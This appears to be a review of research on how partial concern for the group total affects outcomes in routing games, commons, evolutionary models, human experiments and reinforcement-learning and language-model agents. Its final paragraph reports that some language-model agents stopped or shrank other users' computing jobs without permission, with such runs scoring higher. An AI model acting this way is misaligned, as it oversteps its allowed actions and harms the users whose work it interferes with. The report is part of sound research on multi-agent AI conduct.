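Nearly all the models so far assume that every agent puts the same weight on the total. In real groups, some people care about the total and others don't, but they use the same roads and pastures, and the selfish can take whatever the considerate leave. Concern for the total among only some people may then do little for the group, or even harm it. It may also put those people at such a disadvantage that the concern dies out.

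### Parallel roads open to everyone

Chen and colleagues consider drivers who can each use any of several parallel roads. They prove that if delays rise steadily enough with traffic, the average travel time is at most the optimum divided by the average weight that drivers give to the total. For example, if half the drivers give the total full weight and the others give it none, the average travel time is at most twice the optimum.

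The bound also depends on how unequal the weights are. With linear delays and an average weight of 1/2, the bound is 1.07 if all drivers have the same weight and 1.14 if half have full weight and half have none. Chen and colleagues show that, for any given average, the bound is best when all weights are equal and worst when every driver has either full weight or none.

In some networks, the split can still do better than equal weights. The next table uses the earlier choice between a road that always takes an hour and one that slows as the share x of drivers on it rises.

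| Average time in hours | Second road takes x hours | Second road takes 2x hours |
|---|---|---|
| All selfish | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Everyone has r = 1/2 | 0.778 | 0.889 |
| Half have r = 1, half have r = 0 | 0.750 | 1.000 |
| Optimum | 0.750 | 0.875 |

In both versions, the caring half takes the one-hour road and the selfish half takes the other. If the second road takes x hours, half the drivers is the optimal number for it. If it takes 2x hours, the selfish half alone slows it to an hour, so the others' restraint achieves nothing. The average is then 1.14 times the optimum, the highest ratio the bound allows.

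On more complicated networks, mixed populations have no such guarantee. Chen and colleagues point out that the ratio to the optimum can be arbitrarily high even if almost all drivers give full weight to the total and only a few are selfish. If every driver gives the total a weight of 0.9, the ratio is at most 1.11.

### When concern makes traffic worse

A mixed population can also do worse than an entirely selfish one. Brown measures this harm with the perversity index, the worst-case ratio of the total travel time in a mixed population to the total when everyone is selfish. Each driver in Brown's model gives the total either full weight or none. One motivation is the prospect of self-driving cars that choose routes for the common good while human drivers choose routes for their own benefit.

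Brown's worst case needs only three roads. With linear delays and an even split, they are:

- road A, which always takes two hours;
- road B, which takes 2x hours when a share x of the drivers use it;
- road C, which always takes one hour.

Half the drivers have no access to road C. If everyone is selfish, these drivers take road B and the others can all take road C. Every trip takes an hour, and no other arrangement has a lower average.

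Suppose the drivers without access to road C start to give the total full weight. A driver on road B spends an hour there and adds an hour in total to other people's trips, so a caring driver counts road B as two hours, the same as road A. The caring drivers may then all move to road A. If they do, the selfish drivers fill road B, and the average trip rises to an hour and a half. Each caring driver's trip is an hour longer, while the selfish drivers gain nothing, because their trips on road C also took an hour.

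The caring drivers are indifferent between roads A and B in this example, but the harm does not depend on this tie. If road A takes 1.9 hours, the bad outcome is the only equilibrium, with an average travel time of 1.45 hours.

Spreading the same concern evenly among all drivers would avoid the problem. If each has a weight of 1/2, they count road B as an hour and a half when half of them use it. That is less than the two hours on road A and more than the hour on road C, so everyone stays on the original roads.

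For networks made up entirely of roads joined end to end or side by side, Brown finds an exact formula. If delays are polynomials with no power of x above p, the perversity index is

1 + p × (share of caring drivers or share of selfish drivers, whichever is smaller).

| Highest power of x | 10% care | 25% care | 50% care | Price of anarchy if all are selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
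| 4 | 1.40 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.15 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 3.50 | 6.00 | 3.51 |

The index is highest, at 1 + p/2, when half the drivers weigh the total. With linear delays, it exceeds the selfish price of anarchy when between one-third and two-thirds of drivers do so. In the worst case, the outcome with half the drivers weighing the total is therefore further from the selfish outcome than the selfish outcome is from the optimum.

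The formula reflects how much extra delay a caring driver will accept and how many selfish drivers can benefit from it. With delays of degree p, a driver's own delay plus the harm to others is at most p + 1 times the delay alone, so a caring driver accepts a trip up to p + 1 times as long. Few drivers make this sacrifice if few care, and if few are selfish, there are not enough of them to fill the places that caring drivers give up. In these networks, selfish drivers as a group never lose time when others start to care, so all the harm falls on the caring drivers.

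Tolls have the same weakness, because a selfish driver who pays the full toll behaves like a caring one. If half the drivers respond to the toll and half ignore it, average travel time can rise just as much.

### Conditions that rule out the harm

Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, look for networks in which more caring drivers can never raise the total travel time. They prove that three conditions are enough:

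- the network consists of roads joined end to end or side by side;
- every driver may use every route;
- drivers may combine connected roads in any way.

The example with road C breaks only the second condition. Hill and Brown show what can happen when a network breaks only the third. Suppose a trip has two stages, and each stage has a road that always takes an hour and one that takes 2x hours. Drivers can't take both one-hour roads, but they can skip both stages by taking a three-hour bypass.

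When all drivers are selfish, they split evenly between the two routes that combine a one-hour road with a 2x-hour road, and every trip takes two hours. If half the drivers instead give full weight to the total, they may all take the bypass to relieve the others. The selfish half then uses the 2x-hour road in both stages. Their trips still take two hours, but the caring drivers' trips take three, so the average trip time rises by a quarter.

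Outside traffic, *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (Hill, Brown and Paarporn, 2024) studies large populations in which everyone chooses between two options and interacts with everyone else. Adding fully caring agents cannot lower the average payoff if that payoff is a concave function of the share who cooperate, meaning that each additional cooperator adds less to it than the one before. The average then has a single peak, and caring agents move toward it.

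Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 2 each, and when a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 1 and the defector gets 6. If a share u of the population cooperates, the average payoff is 2 + 3u − 2u². When half the population cares about the total, that half cooperates, and the average rises from 2 to 3. The average peaks at 3.125 when three-quarters cooperate. If more than three-quarters care about the total, those beyond three-quarters defect, because another cooperator would lower it.

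Harm is possible when the function is convex and enough agents care about the total. In another of their examples, mutual cooperation pays 21 each, mutual defection 20, a lone defector 22 and a lone cooperator 1. If a fraction u of the population cooperates, the average payoff is 20 − 17u + 18u², which drops to about 16 when 47 percent cooperate, then rises to 21 when everybody does. When at least 47 percent of the population cares about the total, that low point is an equilibrium, and its average payoff is 20 percent below what a selfish population gets.

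This equilibrium is unstable. If slightly more agents cooperate, another cooperator raises the total, so all the remaining caring agents want to cooperate too. Their cooperation does not remove the harm. If 60 percent of the population cares and all of them cooperate, the average is only 16.3, but no single caring agent wants to defect because that would lower it further. The cooperative equilibrium is better than universal defection only if more than 94 percent cooperate.

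### What concern costs the people who have it

Even when the total rises, the agents who care about it may not benefit. In the two-road example where the even split reaches the optimum, selfish drivers' trips fall from an hour to half an hour, while caring drivers' trips still take an hour. In the prisoner's dilemma with the concave average, when half the population cares, cooperators get 2, the same as if everyone defected, and defectors get 4.

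In the commons, a user who is the only one to give weight to the total is worse off for it. Suppose two users share the resource and only one gives the total a weight r. That user takes (1 − r)/(3 − r), and the selfish user takes 1/(3 − r).

| Weights | Caring user's payoff | Selfish user's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | – | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| 1/4 and 0 | 0.099 | 0.132 | 0.231 |
| 1/2 and 0 | 0.080 | 0.160 | 0.240 |
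| 3/4 and 0 | 0.049 | 0.198 | 0.247 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Both 1/2 | 0.122 | – | 0.245 |

With a weight of 1/2, the caring user cuts its take from 0.333 to 0.2. The selfish user responds by taking 0.4 instead of 0.333, which offsets half of the cut. The total payoff still rises by 8 percent, but the caring user loses 28 percent of its payoff and the selfish user gains 44 percent. With full weight, the caring user takes nothing, and the selfish user takes half of the resource, which is the optimal amount.

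If users could choose between weights of 0 and 1/2 on the total, the choice would itself be a prisoner's dilemma. Both are better off if both choose 1/2 (0.122 each) than if both choose 0 (0.111 each), but each is better off choosing 0 whatever the other chooses.

### Selection when nobody can see a weight

People may inherit their concern for others or copy it from those who do well. To see whether this concern would survive, suppose that members of a large population meet in random pairs to share a resource like this one, and that types with higher payoffs become more common.

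If nobody can see anyone else's weight, concern for others dies out. In a selfish population, everyone takes 1/3 and gets 0.111. A newcomer with a weight of 1/2 takes 1/4 and gets only 0.104, because the other user doesn't know the newcomer's weight and still takes 1/3. A spiteful newcomer with a weight of −1/3 takes 0.389 and gets 0.108, which is also less than 0.111. A hidden weight affects only its owner's choice, and the selfish choice is by definition the one that gives the owner the highest payoff given what others do.

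The result changes if similar people tend to meet. Suppose a newcomer meets another newcomer with probability s and a selfish user otherwise. If s is 1/4, newcomers who take 0.3 get 0.1125 on average, more than the selfish users' 0.111, because they sometimes benefit from each other's restraint.

Selection stops when a slight change in use no longer brings a gain. If everyone takes x, a newcomer who takes slightly more gains at the rate 1 − 3x. With probability s, the other user is of the same kind and also takes more, which reduces the newcomer's payoff at the rate x. The gain and the expected loss balance when 1 − 3x = sx, so everyone takes 1/(3 + s). Two users who each put a weight of s on the total would take the same amount. The loss to overuse falls from 11.1 percent of the attainable total at s = 0 to 5.3 percent at s = 1/4.

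Hamilton's rule for relatives follows the same logic. Chen and colleagues add that if individuals can't tell how closely they are related, we should expect their concern for each other to match the average relatedness in the population. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull found in 2013 that when preferences are private and similar people tend to meet, selection favors people who base their choices partly on what they would want everyone to choose. In the commons, such people behave like users who give partial weight to the total.

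### Selection when others can see a weight

If others can see how much weight an agent gives the total, they respond to it, and a favorable response can raise that agent's payoff. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) distinguishes games by the direction of the response. Actions are strategic substitutes if an agent wants to do less when the other does more, as in the commons, and strategic complements if the agent wants to do more, as in teamwork.

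The most profitable weight in a symmetric game has a simple form. Suppose an agent does slightly more. Let D be the direct effect on its own payoff and E the effect on the other's. An agent with weight r stops where

D + rE = 0.

But the other also responds, by b for each unit. Because the game is symmetric, this response changes the first agent's payoff by bE, so that payoff is highest where

D + bE = 0.

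An agent therefore does best with a weight equal to b, the slope of the other's response. Complements favor concern and substitutes favor spite.

In the commons, the slope for a user with weight r is −(1 + r)/2. The only weight that equals its own slope is −1/3. If everyone has this weight, each user takes 0.375 and the total payoff is 0.188, compared with 0.222 for selfish users. Selection by individual payoff therefore leaves the group worse off here than selfishness would.

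Bester and Güth (1994) were the first in this debate to connect the survival of altruism with complements and substitutes. Their paper, *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, which appeared in a journal in 1998, concluded that altruism and self-interest depend on context. Replies by Alex Possajennikov and by Bolle (2000), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable? And envy and malevolence?*, widened the model to include spite. According to *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, the wider model explains why altruism is stable where agents' actions benefit each other and spite is stable where they do harm.

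Alger illustrates the argument with a game in which an agent who does x while the other does y gets

(10 + ky)x − x².

Actions are complements if k is positive and substitutes if it is negative. The stable weight is k/(2 − k), which is 1/3 for k = 1/2 and −1/5 for k = −1/2. If k is zero, neither agent's choice affects what the other wants to do, and selfishness is stable.

In Alger's example, k is −1/2 and a newcomer has a weight of −1/2 in a selfish population. The newcomer does 4.52 instead of 4, its partner cuts back to 3.87, and the newcomer's payoff rises from 16 to 16.02. Even a gain this small is enough for the newcomer's type to spread. Alger cites a proof by Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel that some other preference can invade a selfish population in a broad class of games with smooth payoffs.

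All of this requires agents to read each other's motives correctly. If a selfish agent could pass for a concerned one, it would get the favorable response without having to act on the concern.

### Earning more than a rival

*The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences* (Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi, 1999) seems to contradict the finding that complements favor concern. It studies players who care about both their own payoff and how it compares with the group's average, which gives them a reason to hold others back. If just one player has such preferences, that player earns more than the purely selfish ones in a wide range of symmetric games, with complements as well as substitutes.

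Alger's game shows how both findings can be true. The table gives the payoffs when a newcomer with each weight meets a selfish partner.

| Newcomer's weight | Complements (k = 1/2): newcomer | Complements: partner | Substitutes (k = −1/2): newcomer | Substitutes: partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1/3 | 43.67 | 42.53 | 16.07 | 15.31 |
| 0 | 44.44 | 44.44 | 16.00 | 16.00 |
| 1/3 | 44.63 | 46.49 | 15.70 | 16.74 |

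In both games, the less considerate member of a pair earns more than its partner. With complements, however, a newcomer earns less by being spiteful than by being selfish, and more by being concerned, although its partner gains even more.

The relevant comparison depends on the population. In a large population with random pairs, selfish agents mostly meet each other and get 44.44, so a concerned newcomer, who gets 44.63, does better than most of them. Koçkesen and colleagues consider a small population in which everyone plays with everyone else. A newcomer's competitors are then the same agents who benefit from its concern, so concern puts it at a disadvantage and spite gives it an advantage.

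An arms race illustrates the difference. In *On the Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences*, an earlier version of their paper, Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi (1997) consider two countries whose security depends on the gap between their military budgets. A country that wants to outdo its rival spends more than the rival and gets the higher payoff. But the rival also arms more than it otherwise would, so the aggressive country is worse off than if neither had cared about relative standing.

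The advantage has exceptions. For substitutes, the theorem requires that each player's action always affects the others in the same direction, and that the game among selfish players has only one equilibrium. Koçkesen and colleagues give a counterexample in which two players each choose to yield or fight. Each gets 10 if both yield and 1 if both fight. If only one fights, the fighter gets 15 and the other gets 5. The player who cares about relative payoff can end up yielding, because fighting back would leave both with 1.

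Firms can acquire such motives on purpose. Koçkesen and colleagues show that in Cournot competition, an owner gains by tying a manager's pay partly to relative profit, if the rival knows about the contract. The manager then produces more and the rival cuts back. The rival loses profit, but buyers benefit from higher total output.

### A lone altruist who gains

With complements, a single agent who visibly cares about the total can sometimes gain a great deal. *Unilateral Altruism in Network Routing Games with Atomic Players* (Azad and Musacchio, 2011) constructs a network in which this happens. Two users each send one unit of traffic to the same destination, and each has a direct link. A link causes no delay up to a load of 0.999. Beyond that, delay rises steeply. In this illustration, it costs 0.1 per unit of traffic at a load of 1 and 0.2 at a load of 1.001. Users can also divert traffic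 to each other's links, through connections that cost 90 per unit.

The two users do best together when neither diverts any traffic, which gives each a cost of 0.1. But a selfish user can eliminate the delay on its own link by diverting a thousandth of its traffic, which lowers its cost to about 0.09. This slows the other user's link, so the other diverts traffic too. The more one diverts, the more the other wants to. They end up diverting 5 percent each, which leaves both links as full as before and raises each user's cost to 4.6.

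Suppose one user gives the total a weight of 1/2 and the other, who is selfish, knows this. In one equilibrium, the caring user diverts nothing, because diverting would harm the selfish user too much, and the selfish user diverts only a thousandth. The caring user's cost falls from 4.6 to 0.2, and the selfish user's falls to 0.09. In this example, a weight of about 0.1 is enough.

Azad and Musacchio prove that the gain can be arbitrarily large in more extreme versions of the network, although their proof assumes a user who cares more about the other user than about itself. The caring user may not get the full gain, because with a weight of 1/2 the example has other equilibria in which both users still divert traffic. In the worst of these, the caring user's cost is about 4.5. The gain also requires the selfish user to believe that the other cares, since otherwise it would keep diverting traffic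 to protect itself.

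## Experiments with people and with learning agents

People in experiments usually give others' payoffs some weight, but often less than the models require for the best outcome. Researchers can only infer this weight from people's choices, but they can set it directly in software agents and measure how the group's total payoff changes.

### Weights in public goods games

In *Private costs and public benefits*, Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002) had 32 students each make ten decisions about how many of 25 tokens to keep and how many to contribute to their group. Students earned 5 cents for each token they kept. For each token they contributed, they got back 2 or 4 cents, and every other member of their group of two or four received between 2 and 12 cents. Students did not learn each other's choices while making these decisions, and a die roll determined which decision they were paid for.

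This design varies the cost of giving separately from its benefit to others, so the students' choices can be used to estimate how they trade one against the other. The estimated weight r for the whole group is 0.10, meaning that a typical student would give up at most 10 cents to bring others a dollar.

The experiment varied the incentives rather than the weight, so each game has its own threshold weight. This threshold is the net cost of contributing a token divided by the token's total benefit to others. Each token contributed raises the total by the same amount, so the share of tokens contributed equals the share of the possible gain that the group achieved.

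| Threshold for r | Number of games | Share of tokens contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3 | 26% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.17 | 3 | 44% |
| 0.08 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.06 | 1 | 57% |

A weight of 0.10 exceeds the threshold in only three of the ten games. If every student had exactly this weight and made no mistakes, they would have contributed everything in those three games and nothing in the other seven.

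The earlier public goods game with four players and a multiplier of 1.6 is one of the games with a threshold of 1/2. Students contributed 20 percent of their tokens in that game. Yet Goeree and colleagues estimated no individual weight above 0.45, so concern for others alone can't explain these contributions.

### Mistakes that look like generosity

The model assumes that students' choices are noisy, meaning that they usually choose options with a higher weighted payoff but sometimes choose worse ones. This follows an approach that Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998) developed in *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games*. A selfish student's best choice is to contribute nothing, so that student can only make a mistake by contributing.

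At the estimated noise level, the formula implies that completely selfish students would contribute an average of 5.4 tokens in the game with a multiplier of 1.6. A weight of 0.10 raises this only to 6.4. In the game with the lowest threshold, the same weight raises the average from 9.6 to 14.8. In *Altruism, reputation and noise in linear public goods experiments*, Palfrey and Prisbrey (1996) likewise attribute unexpectedly high contributions to random variation and a few altruistic players.

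A linear model, which puts a single weight on the total outcome, also does not capture how people respond to the number of beneficiaries. Students gave 7.7 tokens when each token brought one other person 6 cents, but 4.9 when it brought three others 2 cents each. The cost and the total benefit were the same, so the model predicts equal contributions. In a follow-up with groups of up to 12, the model overestimated how much contributions would rise with group size.

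The weight per person therefore seems to shrink as the group grows, which weakens the case for optimism about large groups. In the n-player prisoner's dilemma with b = 2 and c = 1, a fixed weight of 0.10 is enough for any group of six or more, but a shrinking weight may not be enough.

### Who is ahead, and who behaved badly

Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, collected 1,697 decisions from 467 participants in 29 simple games. In some games, one person chose between two pairs of payoffs for themselves and another person. The table shows what share of people gave up some of their own payoff to help the other person.

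| Own payoff | Other's payoff | Threshold for r | Share who gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 → 375 | 400 → 750 | 0.07 | 49% |
| 600 → 500 | 300 → 700 | 0.25 | 33% |
| 700 → 600 | 200 → 600 | 0.25 | 73% |
| 800 → 400 | 0 → 400 | 1.00 | 22% |

If each person had one fixed weight, more people should give at a threshold of 0.07 than at 0.25. But giving was most common when it helped someone much poorer catch up. The groups were small and came from two cities, which may explain some of the differences.

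Charness and Rabin use the second movers' choices across the games to estimate the weight separately for people who are ahead and people who are behind. In their formula, the weights on oneself and the other person add up to 1, so r is the ratio of the two. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combines 289 estimates from 40 articles that use a model of inequality aversion. For two people, these estimates can also be converted to r.

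| Estimate | Published figure | Weight r |
|---|---|---|
| Goeree and colleagues, all games | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Charness and Rabin, one weight for all situations | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Charness and Rabin, when ahead | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Charness and Rabin, when behind | −0.01 | about 0 |
| Nunnari and Pozzi, when ahead | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Nunnari and Pozzi, when behind | 0.47 (aversion) | −0.32 |

This difference can make people conditional cooperators, who contribute only if others do. In a public goods game with two players and a multiplier of 1.6, for example, the threshold weight is 1/4. If the other player contributes, a person who withheld would be ahead. The average weight for people who are ahead is 0.49 in the meta-analysis, so a person with that weight contributes. If the other player withholds, a person who contributed would be behind, where the weight is negative, so they withhold too. The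 same person would seem to have a weight above 1/4 with one partner and below it with another.

People also respond to how others have behaved. About half were willing to give up 25 units so that the other person could gain 350. In another version, the other person had first turned down 550 each in the hope of getting 750. Only 7 percent in Barcelona and 18 percent in Berkeley were then willing to make the same sacrifice. Both amounts were unchanged, so a fixed weight on the total outcome cannot explain the drop.

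Most of this evidence comes from students, who may be unusually selfish. *Online Appendix for Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness) discusses a sample of roughly 1,000 American adults in which 16.2 percent of those under 40 were close to selfish, compared with 30 to 40 percent of students. *Social Preferences Across Subject Pools* (Epper, Senn and Fehr, 2024) finds altruistic, selfish and inequality-averse types in the general population but no inequality-averse type among students, so a single average weight would hide the differences between these groups.

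Outside the laboratory, researchers often don't know people's own payoffs either. A driver who takes a slower road may want to spare others a delay or may just like the view. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) studies this problem mathematically and with simulated agents. It proves that observing agents in one group generally isn't enough to determine their own rewards, even if their weights are known. Observing each agent in two sufficiently different groups can resolve most of the ambiguity.

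### Agents trained on a mix of rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward, so researchers can choose the weight by changing the reward. Willis and colleagues did this in a 2025 study with three environments from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games. Each agent split part of its reward among the others, as in the researchers' earlier game, at weights r from 0.05 to 1.

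In both Commons Harvest and Clean Up, seven agents pick apples. In Commons Harvest, apples grow back more slowly as fewer remain in a patch, and not at all once the patch is bare. In Clean Up, apples grow only if someone keeps a river clean. The researchers first trained selfish agents and then gradually raised the weight, to test whether the agents would abandon selfish habits. The table gives the group's average reward over five training runs, for weights near the point where the reward stopped improving.

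| Weight r | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 208 | – |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.40 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.50 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.60 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.75 | – | 4,313 |

In Commons Harvest, the reward nearly doubled between weights of 0.33 and 0.40. In Clean Up, it rose more gradually, and a weight of 0.33 produced 79 percent of the best result. Willis and colleagues put the required weight between 0.33 and 0.40 in Commons Harvest and between 0.40 and 0.50 in Clean Up. These ranges are rough because they come from only five runs. Agents that had previously trained alone learned to cooperate at slightly lower weights.

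Concern for the total outcome did not remove all the inefficiency in Commons Harvest. Even at full weight, the seven agents together collected less than one agent could alone. They would all have done better if six had waited in a corner while the seventh picked, and all seven had shared the harvest.

In the third environment, Externality Mushrooms, raising the weight lowered the group's reward slightly. Five agents choose among mushrooms that benefit themselves, everyone or only the others. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so selfish agents also gain in the long run from eating the kind that benefits everyone. Agents that trained in the full group from the start failed to discover this, but agents that began alone and gained companions one by one did, so the obstacle was difficulty in learning rather than selfishness.

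These agents also exchanged actual rewards. In Clean Up, one agent came to clean full-time and picked no apples, but it received a share of the other agents' rewards. An agent that only cared about the others would have behaved the same way but received nothing.

Earlier calculations by Willis and colleagues show that such transfers work best when agents give to those whose cooperation benefits them. In the game they studied, three players who share equally can keep at most 60 percent of their rewards. The limit is the same if each player's cooperation benefits only the next player, but it rises to 75 percent if each then shares only with the player whose cooperation benefits it. Either way, each player needs a weight of 1/3 on the one player it can help, so giving a share to anyone else achieves nothing.

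### When partial weight does better than full weight

Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, also trained seven agents in Clean Up. Each maximized the logarithm of its own expected reward plus α times the sum of the logarithms of the others' rewards. This only resembles r, because the weight on another agent's reward now depends on who has more. It equals

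α × own reward ÷ other's reward.

With α = 0.7, an agent that expects 20 apples gives an agent that expects 10 a weight of 1.4, and an agent that expects 40 a weight of 0.35. It gives more weight to agents that expect less, as many people in the experiments cared more about those who had less.

With the main training method, groups with α = 0.7 collected the most apples. Groups with α = 0.2 did less well because agents had too little reason to clean the river, and groups with α = 1 did worst. With a second, less stable method, α = 0.5 did best.

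In theory, when agents put full weight on an objective, its best outcome is an equilibrium, so the poor result at α = 1 probably reflects how the agents learn. When seven agents maximize the plain total, six-sevenths of the weight in each agent's training signal is on other agents' rewards, which makes it hard for an agent to tell what its own actions achieved. Groups trained on the plain total collected only about 40 apples, compared with about 120 for groups trained on the sum of logarithms. In the plain-total groups, two agents picked apples while the others cleaned or did nothing.

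The case against full weight is still weak. Xu and colleagues used 300,000 time steps in total, while Willis and colleagues used 18 million at each stage. Willis and colleagues found that agents with full weight did learn to cooperate. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that apples grew back too quickly to be really scarce.

### Language-model agents on shared roads

Agents built on language models now make decisions on people's behalf. Tests of these agents have mostly varied what they know or whom they serve, rather than how much weight they give the total outcome.

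In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had groups of 50 agents running on GPT language models choose between two roads. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes.

Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, so even a selfish agent had reason to leave. The problem was that the agents predicted the others' choices poorly, not that they lacked concern for them. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80.

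Ezaki and colleagues did not ask anyone to take a slower road for the common good, so their results don't show how many people would comply. Even modest compliance could help. In the earlier two-road example, moving one driver in five to the slower road closes 64 percent of the gap. On other networks, selfish drivers might cancel the benefit.

### Language-model agents on shared budgets

Identical agents can also fail to divide themselves between two resources. In one test in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine jobs were waiting, with room for six at A and two at B. When the agents saw a record of an earlier success, every one chose A in all 24 trials, so they completed six jobs instead of eight. If one agent had moved to B, it would have completed a seventh job without leaving any other agent worse off. Even if the agents had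 cared more about the total, they would not have known which of them should move. To address this, one treatment gives each agent a private random number and sends those with a number below 0.22 to B.

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), small language models repeatedly decide whether to try to use a resource without knowing its capacity or how many others want it. More sophisticated agents nearly eliminate overload when the resource is abundant but can make it worse when the resource is scarce.

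*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) comes closer to testing concern for the total. It compares a coordinator, a single agent that serves every user, with teams in which each agent serves one user. The coordinator resembles an agent that gives full weight to the total outcome, but it also receives everyone's requests and makes all the decisions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weight.

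In one environment, four to sixteen researchers share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64 percent of the best possible value. A team whose agents could exchange messages achieved 30 percent, and a team without messages achieved 7 percent. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32, 12 and 2 percent. Teams also did worse than the coordinator at scheduling patients, merging software changes and arranging group orders.

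Much of the loss came from agents that did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. Adding a team lead told to maximize the total value helped at every team size, even though the other agents still served their own users. This resembles a mixed population in which one member gives full weight to the total and can guide the rest.

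Some remedies did not change whose interests the agents served. When agents arranged group orders, one agent often completed the order before reading a message about another user's request. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73 percent of the reruns honored the request, compared with 46 percent without the rule.

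An agent that avoids harming any particular user may also leave the group with a lower total. In the computing environment, some models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission several times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, perhaps because it freed the budget for more valuable work.
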